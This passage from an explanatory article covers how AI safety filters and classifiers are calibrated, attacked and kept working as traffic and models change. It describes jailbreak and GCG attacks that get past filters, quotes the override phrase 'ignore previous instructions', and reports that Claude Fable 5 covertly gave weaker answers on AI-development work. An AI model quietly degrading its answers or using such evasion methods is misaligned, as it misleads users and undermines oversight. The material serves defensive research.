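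3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the nonconformity scores and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new text, return every label to which the filter gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 texts and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest nonconformity score. If q is 0.7, the filter returns every label with a probability of at least 30%. A text with a 90% probability of being hateful gets only the label "hateful". A text with a 60% probability of being hateful gets both labels, which amounts to abstaining.

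The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 texts and the new one is equally likely. This holds if all 1,000 are independent draws from the same source. Leaving ties aside, the new text's nonconformity score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even if the filter is poor or badly calibrated, but such a filter has to return both labels more often.

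Achintalwar and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which tends to give difficult texts both labels and easy texts only one. It improved F1 by 3%, a modest gain given that the score excludes the texts on which the detector abstained.

Exchangeability is a strong condition for a deployed filter. IBM's team calibrated its method on held-out validation data. If that data consisted of the same kinds of headlines and posts as the training set, the guarantee did not extend to employees' conversations with language models. Conformal methods exist for some kinds of shift, but they need extra information or assumptions about how the traffic has changed.

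Even with exchangeable data, 95% coverage allows more than 5% of the single labels to be wrong. Suppose the filter returns both labels for 20% of texts. Those two-label sets always contain the correct label, so all the errors, which can affect up to 5% of texts, fall on the other 80%. Up to 6.25% of the single labels can therefore be wrong.

For rare harms, the basic guarantee is almost useless. In the million-message example, a filter that always returns "safe" is right 99.99% of the time and misses every harmful message. It is better to calibrate on harmful examples alone, so that the set includes "harmful" for at least 95% of harmful messages. This works with as few as 19 examples and still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the harmful messages themselves look the same. However, it doesn't limit how many harmless messages also receive the label "harmful". If 1% of them do, the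 filter will send reviewers about 10,000 harmless messages for every million messages it processes.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on Fable's answers. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

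This figure is the share of sessions with at least one flag, so it can't be compared directly with a false positive rate for messages. Long sessions have more opportunities for a false alarm. If a filter has a 0.1% chance of flagging each harmless request, independently of the others, a session of 50 such requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. Flags on real requests tend to cluster, since a user debugging security software may trigger many in a row.

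The figure also includes requests that Anthropic intended to reroute. The company chose to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a student's question about cell division could be harmless and still fall under the classifier's rules. More accurate training would not have prevented such flags, though it could help with others that fell outside the rules.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe pass. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that only slightly lowers a request's score may only get a harmless request through that the filter would normally block.

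Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model on June 12. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

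Users and testers noticed the filters quickly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Independent organisations had trouble evaluating the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

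Fable 5 drew its strongest criticism for giving deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected only 0.03% of traffic, but researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether they were getting the model's best answer. The company apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

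Hidden false positives are worse than visible ones for both the user and the operator. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, and complaints help the operator find mistakes. A user who just gets a poor answer may not know that a filter was involved. But attackers can also use visible notices to learn which wordings to avoid.

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a biology classifier retrained on narrower rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests (those that could serve beneficial or harmful purposes), but the announcement gives no recall figure. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

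Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session and 85% fewer for medical and biological questions. The 85% figure may be the August improvement counted again. By then, the false alarms had already hurt Anthropic commercially. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

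### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Suppose that each false alarm costs C and each harmful message that gets through costs H. If a message has a probability p of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

p · H > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + H).

If missing a harmful message is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block every message with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. For a filter trained on balanced data and used where one message in 10,000 is harmful, that chance corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.91. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the score threshold falls to about 0.01, and the filter should block many messages that are almost certainly harmless.

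Anthropic uses this reasoning to defend its biology safeguards. It argues that misuse could be catastrophic and that dangerous work can look the same as beneficial research. Developing a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. It also says that without a broad filter it would have had to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority of users who never ask about biology. Rerouting also reduces C, since an answer from a somewhat weaker model is usually much better than no answer.

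The argument depends heavily on H, which is very hard to estimate. Most harmful requests would not lead to a catastrophe even if the model answered them, and blocking a request prevents no harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, then, blocking that technique did little to limit attackers but made the model less useful to ordinary programmers.

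False alarms can also reduce safety. If a filter blocks a security engineer fixing a vulnerability or a scientist working on a vaccine, C includes some of the harm the filter is meant to prevent. If C left out this harm, a large enough H would justify blocking an entire subject, which is close to what Anthropic did with biology at launch.

Even if H is large, lowering the threshold further is worthwhile only if the extra catches justify the extra false alarms. In the million-message example, the filter raises about 11 false alarms for each harmful message it catches. If a lower threshold would catch three of the five missed messages but add 9,000 false alarms, it would add 3,000 false alarms for each extra catch. The average of 11 is therefore a poor guide to whether the operator should lower the threshold.

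A filter that ranks messages better can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through, and critics who accept Anthropic's priorities are asking for this. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's decision to put avoiding missed harms first understandable, but urges Anthropic to cut the rate of interventions to 1% and then to 0.1%.

Another option is to treat groups of users differently. Anthropic gives selected cybersecurity organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, and at Fable 5's launch it planned a similar programme for biologists. The odds formula supports a higher threshold for vetted users if vetting lowers the base rate. If only one in a million of their messages is harmful and a missed message does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold on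 the uncorrected score rises from 0.91 to 0.999. But an attacker who passes the vetting or steals a vetted account may be unusually capable. H would then be larger for this group, which would justify a lower threshold.

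## When inputs and models change after training

A filter can become less accurate after launch even if nobody changes it. Users' habits change, for example from typing short questions into a chatbot to pasting in whole documents. Attackers change their methods because the filter blocks the old ones. The operator may also update the guarded model, which changes the activations that a probe reads. Filters that read only text are less affected by such updates, although a new model may write longer or differently worded answers.

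### Attackers look for mistakes

When ordinary users change their habits, their new messages may happen to be harder or easier for the filter. Attackers keep trying until something gets through, and then they use it again. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways to disguise a harmful request, and a filter always catches 99 of them and always misses the other one. Its recall is 99%. If every attacker switches to the disguise that works, recall falls to zero, although the filter handles each disguise exactly as before. In general, if a share wₖ of attacks use disguise k and the filter catches a share rₖ of those, then

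recall = Σ wₖ · rₖ,

and attackers shift the weights wₖ towards disguises with a low rₖ. Average recall on a fixed collection of attacks can therefore be a poor guide to recall after launch.

An attacker who tries the disguises in random order needs about 50 attempts on average to find the gap. An operator can slow this search by banning accounts after repeated flags, but anyone who succeeds can publish the method. The operator may then have to change the filter's design, as Anthropic did when it moved to exchange classifiers.

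How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the filter. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports three attacks on a filter built on DeBERTa, a small encoder. Ready-made jailbreak templates got harmful prompts past the filter only 1% of the time. A language model that rewrote each prompt up to 20 times, using the filter's score as feedback, succeeded with 1 prompt in 30. GCG, an attack that uses a model's weights to search for a string of tokens to add to the prompt, succeeded with 47 of 100. Attackers have the weights of open guard models but usually not those of a company's private filter.

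One defence is to compare the filter's score with that of a second classifier. Llama Guard 3's score differed sharply from the DeBERTa filter's on 37 of the 49 attacked prompts that the filter scored as safe. But the attack had targeted only the DeBERTa filter. In a separate test, Leong ran the search against two versions of a larger DeBERTa model at once. Both versions had originally scored 13 prompts as unsafe, and after the search they both scored 6 of those as safe.

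### Ten months of jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime (Piet et al., April 2025) is the most detailed study of changing attacks. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real messages from WildChat, but the researchers had to reconstruct most of the attack traffic.

The researchers started with 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Each template had a gap for a harmful request. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks. Half the time they drew in proportion to a template's votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known, and otherwise in proportion to how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks. Another 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts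 from sites such as Reddit and Discord, which the researchers filtered and relabelled, largely by hand. They then filled almost every template with a different harmful request.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Over the nine months, it missed 4.2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It still did better on this data than Meta's PromptGuard. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.0% of jailbreaks and PromptGuard missed 13.1%.

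### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand would be far too expensive, so the researchers tried self-training, in which a detector learns from its own verdicts:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector trains on them.
2. For a week, the detector classifies every new prompt.
3. At the end of the week, these prompts join the training set, with the detector's verdicts as their labels.
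4. The detector retrains on everything collected so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

Self-training works well when attacks change gradually. Suppose a detector recognises any jailbreak that differs from a training example in at most three sentences, and people change two more sentences every week. A fixed detector misses the jailbreak from the second week on, when at least four sentences differ from the original. A detector that retrains weekly on its own labels keeps catching it, because each version differs from the previous one in only two sentences. If someone rewrites five sentences at once, however, the detector labels the result "harmless" and then trains on that wrong label, which can make later copies even harder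 to catch.

The method also needs a good start and frequent retraining. The table gives recall over the test period for several versions of the experiment.

| Setup | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
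| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Smaller language model | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Classification head on a frozen model | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With only a week of initial labels and monthly retraining, self-training barely helped. It made the classification head slightly worse, which is relevant to probes because they are also small classifiers on top of a model that doesn't change. The researchers ran each variation only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

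In another experiment, the detector was retrained only on the prompts it was least certain about, to save computation. With the most uncertain half, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Uncertain prompts are useful when people label them, but they are also the ones a detector is most likely to mislabel.

The experiment favoured self-training. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat came from at most 76 templates, each appearing about 40 times on average, so much of the task was to recognise a known template with a new request in it. Jailbreaks also made up about a sixth of the data. In a service where only one message in 10,000 is an attack, about 90% of the messages the detector labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and retraining on them might teach it to repeat its false alarms.

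Piet and colleagues assume that labels are fixed and that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The people on JailbreakChat were trying to defeat chatbots' safety training, and no one was searching for prompts that this detector would miss. An attacker who found one could benefit from self-training, since every use of the prompt would add another example labelled "harmless".

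### Attacks unlike any in the training data

The researchers tested sudden change with two automated attacks that are not in their dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. Among prompts that got a harmful answer from the model, the self-trained detector caught only 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks.

For such cases they built an "active monitor", which needs no training on labelled jailbreaks. It checks what a suspicious prompt does instead of what it looks like:

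1. OpenAI's moderation filter checks the guarded model's answer. The monitor continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a template and a harmful request. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor classifies the template as a jailbreak.

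Counting types of harm helps exclude prompts that work for only one purpose. For example, a long violent story may make the model continue the story no matter what request the monitor inserts. All ten answers would then contain violence, which counts as only one type of harm.

The monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. On ordinary jailbreaks it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, with 95.9% recall on those that produced harmful answers, at a 1% false positive rate. It acts only after the model has answered, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them. Because it relies on a moderation filter to recognise harmful answers, it can find new disguises for known harms but may miss new harms.

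Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could review what the monitor finds and add examples to the detector's training set. Sangfor already has people confirm new jailbreak techniques before training its guard on them. Ming and colleagues describe how staff collect techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Language models then work out the rewriting rules behind each technique, such as the vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese, and apply them to existing harmful and harmless requests. The harmless versions train the guard not to treat classical Chinese itself as a sign of an attack. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The team could previously handle only three or four a month.

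Other proposals update the filter without human involvement. The self-retraining guard in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which missed the misinformation in Sangfor's tests, reached its best performance on new kinds of jailbreak after a median of two update steps. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for public jailbreak datasets every week or month and adds examples from the popular ones to its stores of known attacks. This should help against widely shared attacks, but not against methods that an attacker keeps private. Someone could also publish a dataset with wrong labels, and selecting popular datasets is weak protection against that.

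### Updates to the guarded model

An update to the guarded model can make a probe fail even if the traffic stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated model updates by adding noise to embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings of 10,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones. A small amount of noise reduced its AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

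The classifier's confidence stays high because it depends on how far the logit is from zero in either direction. If noise changes a logit from 2 to −2, the estimated probability of toxicity falls from 0.88 to 0.12, which reverses the classification but leaves the confidence the same. Sahoo and colleagues found that confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the mistakes they counted. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss such a failure.

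However, the noise was not as small as it sounds. The researchers scaled each embedding to a length of 1. An embedding with 896 numbers then has a typical value of about 1/√896 ≈ 0.033. They added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each number, so the noise vector as a whole had a length of about

0.02 · √896 ≈ 0.6.

Random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.6) ≈ 31°, not the 1° given in the paper. Sahoo and colleagues report similar collapses after adding the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it changes all the logits by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect the order of the scores, and AUC depends only on that order. They warn that their noise may not resemble real updates and list the size of real drift as unknown.

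Later work suggests that real updates can move activations about that far, but with much less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them to two successors of each model. One was a chat model from the same developer, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. In a preliminary run, a prompt's activations in the reasoning models were rotated roughly 16° to 38° from its activations in the base model. After reinforcement learning alone, the angle was only about 1° in the models tested.

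The unchanged probes' AUC shifted by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°.

Random noise differs from text to text, so it mixes harmful and harmless texts together, but an update that rotates all the activations in roughly the same way can keep the two groups separate. In a simple model where both groups are round clouds of the same size, a rotation of θ multiplies the distance between them along the probe's direction by cos θ. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the distance, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to only about 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models did slightly better than this calculation predicts, and the two groups were also somewhat easier to separate in the successors than in the base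 models.

An old threshold can stop working even when the AUC is stable. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. An update could therefore cause many more false alarms even if the probe ranks prompts as well as before.

Smaller model updates sometimes degrade probes more than larger ones do. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models after 12 routine updates. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the median AUC by less than 0.01. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Across all tests, AUC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for personal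 information probes and 36% for harmful prompt probes. For harmful prompts, the median loss in AUC was only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The two studies are less contradictory than they appear. Duan also trained one kind of probe on XSTest, and that kind was by far the most stable, with a large drop in only 8% of tests. Tsatsos's probes may have kept working partly because the distinction in XSTest is easy to preserve. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan tested six layers of every model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) supports the finding that fine-tuning is the greater danger. It reports clear losses for standard probes after models were trained to refuse harmful requests, but no comparable drop after quantization alone.

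The information that a probe needs usually survives the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. It was often unnecessary to train a new probe, because the old one could be made to work by translating the new activations. If φ_old(x) and φ_new(x) are a prompt's activations in the two versions of the model, the method looks for a transformation A such that

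A · φ_new(x) ≈ φ_old(x)

for a set of unlabelled prompts. The old probe then reads A · φ_new(x). This repaired all 111 damaged cases in a targeted test. The standard for a repair was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUC was enough, but for harmful prompts the method restored AUC completely. It does require the operator to run the same prompts through both versions of the model.

Model updates are easier to prepare for than changes in traffic, because the operator knows when they will happen. The old labelled test set is still valid, so the operator can run it through the new model and choose a new threshold before release.

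### Alarms on a stream of scores

Operators get no such warning when traffic changes, and they rarely have labels for new messages. They do have the filter's scores, and a sudden change in those may be a sign of trouble. Leong tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how different two sets of scores are. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference scores that are at most s, and F_new(s) the same share for the latest 100 scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

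D = max over s of | F_new(s) − F_ref(s) |.

If 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.5 but only 70% of the latest scores are, D is at least 0.25. An alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold, which Leong chose by running the method on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

The main experiment used four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The alarm eventually went off in every run, so the other 13.2% of runs had false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

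These results come from an abrupt change, from entirely harmless traffic to mostly harmful traffic. In a simulation that mixed the two kinds, the alarm reliably detected the change only when at least 20% of the new traffic was of the second kind, and it then took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. That share is still hundreds of times higher than the share of harmful messages in a service where one in 10,000 is harmful.

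False alarms are also a serious problem. Depending on the classifier, they occurred in 2% to 10% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams. At those rates, a service that handles a million messages a day would have roughly 40 to 190 false alarms in that time. The operator would have to raise the threshold, which would make the alarm slower. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

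A filter's scores can change without any loss of accuracy. If a popular video leads thousands of people to try a well-known jailbreak, the scores will change sharply even if the filter catches every attempt. One of the five kinds of change in the experiment was meant to hide harmful requests in long harmless texts, but because of a length limit, the classifiers received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 texts. The alarm still went off after an average of 25 to 47 prompts, so the unfamiliar style was probably the main trigger.

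A filter can also become much less accurate without setting off an alarm. Leong streamed 22 GCG attacks that the DeBERTa filter had missed. DeBERTa's scores produced no valid detection in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks received the same low scores as harmless prompts. Llama Guard classified most of the same prompts as harmful, and its scores set off the alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The alarm was more likely to go off for the classifier that was still working. With only 22 attacks, the exact rates mean little, but any alarm that relies only on a filter's scores has this weakness.

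*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes monitoring representations of incoming attacks and raising an alarm when they no longer resemble attacks from any known source. The operator would then investigate or recalibrate, while the ordinary filter continued to screen each prompt. Someone still has to label some of the new traffic to find out whether the filter's accuracy has fallen.

### Adjusting the filter after an alarm

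Leong also tested whether a filter can adjust itself after an alarm without new labels. The method builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and normally requires that new texts come from the same source as the calibration texts. Under covariate shift, it is possible to correct for a known change by giving each calibration text a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Texts that have become more common get more weight. The method then uses the smallest q for which texts with a nonconformity score of at most q make up 90% of the total weight.

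Suppose 90% of the calibration texts are short, with nonconformity scores up to 0.2, and 10% are long, with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.7. Without weights, q is about 0.2. If half the new texts are long, each long calibration text gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each short one a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The short texts now make up half the total weight, so q has to rise to about 0.6 to cover 80% of the long ones as well.

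In practice, w(x) is unknown, so Leong estimated it by training a logistic regression on the filter's embeddings to tell old texts from new ones. The weights were limited to between 0.1 and 10. This method failed for three of the four filters because there were only about 500 texts, while each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers. With more numbers than texts, a linear classifier can usually separate the two groups perfectly, even if the difference it finds is meaningless. It then rated every old text as extremely unlikely to occur in the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the adjustment did almost nothing.

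In a further test, Leong randomly divided harmless texts from a single source into two groups. For one of the filters, the logistic regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training texts, but on other texts its AUC was 0.53, close to chance. There was no real difference between the groups, so it had memorised the training texts.

Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most solved much of the problem. On public jailbreaks, the share of texts whose label set contained the correct label rose from about 0.55 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.69 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, against a target of 0.90. With 128 directions, the weights of both filters collapsed again.

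The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to these results, even with fewer dimensions, because the share of harmful texts changed as well as the wording. All the calibration texts were harmless, while all the new texts were labelled "harmful". Leong did not measure how often the filters returned both labels. The filters may therefore have improved largely by abstaining on many more texts, which someone would then have to review.

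## When the definition of harm changes

A trained filter reproduces the definition of harm behind its labels. When the operator changes that definition, some labels that were right when annotators wrote them become wrong. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, so a service that expands from one country to the other needs a different label for the same message. A new product can also make old labels wrong. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), who built a filter for the game platform Roblox, note in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that talk about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for minors.

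Suppose a filter makes no mistakes under the old policy and flags 100 of 10,000 messages. A new policy permits 20 of the flagged messages and forbids 60 of the others. If nobody retrains the filter, it still flags the same 100 messages, so its precision falls to 80% and its recall to 57% (80 of 140). A test set with the old labels would still show a perfect result. Alarms that compare new scores with old ones would not go off, because neither the messages nor the scores have changed.

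When the definition of harm changes, developers usually relabel the data and retrain the filter, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the biology rules for Claude Fable 5. Some newer filters instead take the policy as input along with the text, so the operator can change the rules without retraining.

### Filters made for other rules

A ready-made filter can miss harms its operator wants to block from the first day of use. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general language models on the same tests. In a single run, Azure's text filter caught at least 90% of the prompts about hate, sex and self-harm, which it is designed to detect, but only 13% of those about invading privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks.

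Roblox's policy has 25 categories, including some that few other companies need, such as asking for donations or directing users to other platforms. Nandwana and colleagues tested guard models on 2,872 exchanges, 892 of which broke these rules. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.035, so it missed nearly all of them. About a fifth of the violations concerned terrorism or hate speech, which Llama Guard's own list covers. Roblox probably sets different limits within those categories, perhaps because so many of its users are children.

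Researchers can also be too quick to blame a filter's poor results on category mismatch. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report an F1 of zero for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on a mixture of nine jailbreak collections. They argue that the model's 14 categories don't include attacks such as "ignore previous instructions", so it was right to pass them under its own policy. But the model also flagged none of the 3,196 malicious prompts in a second test. These prompts came from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which mostly contain direct requests for harmful help. Llama Guard's categories cover such requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught 97% of them in Fomin's comparison. Majhi and colleagues say the zero is not a parsing error, but some other fault in how they ran the model seems likelier than a mismatch.

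Filters can even be built on different definitions of an attack. PIGuard, a detector for prompt injections, caught 92% of the injections in BELLS-O and flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts in the same datasets. In the jailbreak datasets, however, it flagged 58.5% of the harmless prompts. Many of these are innocent requests phrased like jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues label them harmless because they judge what the user wants, not the phrasing. A company that wants to block every attempt to manipulate its model might label them as attacks, which would make many of PIGuard's flags correct.

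### Reading the policy along with the text

A policy-reading filter takes as input a written policy and the text to classify. Llama Guard does this in a simple form, since its prompt lists categories. Newer filters accept a longer document with definitions, exceptions and examples.

A filter that takes the policy P as input estimates p(y | x, P) instead of p(y | x). When the operator rewrites a rule, the policy in the input changes, but the right answer for each combination of text and policy stays the same. This turns concept shift into covariate shift. The operator no longer needs to retrain the filter for every new rule, but the filter has to work on policies unlike those in its training data.

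A filter learns to use the policy only if ignoring it raises the training loss. If every text had the same label under every policy, the filter could reach the lowest possible loss from the text alone. If half the policies forbid a text and half allow it, the best score a filter can give without using the policy is 0.5, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A filter that applies each policy correctly can bring the loss close to zero.

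In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build training data for the model of the same name, a fine-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and then four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict. For some areas, they also made three to five versions of every policy through small changes, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. An area could end up with 15 to 25 policies that gave conflicting labels to the same texts.

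To reduce labelling work, the team had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase each policy. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled the texts under both wordings, and people reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. The team then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This is a good way to find vague wording, but nobody reviews a text if the tool makes the same mistake under both wordings.

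The need for clear policies also limits which rules CoPE can learn to follow. The team left out any rule that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so there is little reason to expect CoPE to do well on misinformation or fraud.

CoPE outputs a single token, 0 or 1, in less than 200 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two slower open-weight models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason about the developer's policy before giving a verdict. According to the news site TechInformed, they build on OpenAI's internal safety reasoner, the kind of model that checks conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. A moderator can read the reasoning to see which rule the model applied, but the reasoning may be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025)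 lists hallucinated chains of thought among the models' safety challenges.

### Results on unfamiliar policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variants they had kept out of its training data. They also gave GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, the same policies. The table shows F1 scores, and a dash means the paper reports no result for that guard model.

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
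|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech (outside dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | – | 0.52 |

GPT-4o caught only 17% of the harassment, but everything it flagged as harassment was a violation. It caught 89% of the toxic speech, but more than a third of those flags were wrong. It may have relied partly on its own definitions, which were narrower than the written policy for harassment and broader for toxic speech.

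CoPE's lead is weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar policies. The held-out policies were variants within areas it had trained on, so a new hate speech policy could fall between stricter and looser ones from training. Most of the test labels also came from the same process as the training labels. On the outside dataset, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o, and both guard models with fixed categories came within 0.02. Giving a model the policy seems to add little when the policy is close to the common idea of hate speech.

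Nandwana and colleagues report a more severe test, though they don't present it as one. Their filter, Roblox Guard 1.0, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 384,000 examples. They kept each dataset's own categories instead of merging them into one list, so that the model would learn to use whatever list it received. On Roblox's benchmark, its F1 was 0.796, compared with 0.663 for GPT-4o. But language models had written and labelled nearly half the training examples using Roblox's own policy. When the researchers left these out and trained only on three public datasets, F1 fell to 0.203, although the model still received Roblox's categories during the test. Training on the three datasets' categories was not enough for the model to apply Roblox's categories reliably.

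The version without synthetic data also failed to produce valid verdicts on HarmBench, which may explain part of this drop. Of the seven models compared on outside datasets, the full model had the highest F1 on ToxicChat (0.791) and the lowest on OpenAI's moderation dataset (0.703).

GLiGuard, the small encoder, reads its label names as input, so in principle an operator could add a new label. Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests of other label lists to future work, but their results show that whether a longer list helps can depend on the policy. Treating any detected harm category as unsafe raised F1 on HarmBench from 0.958 to 0.990 but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 0.730 to 0.690.

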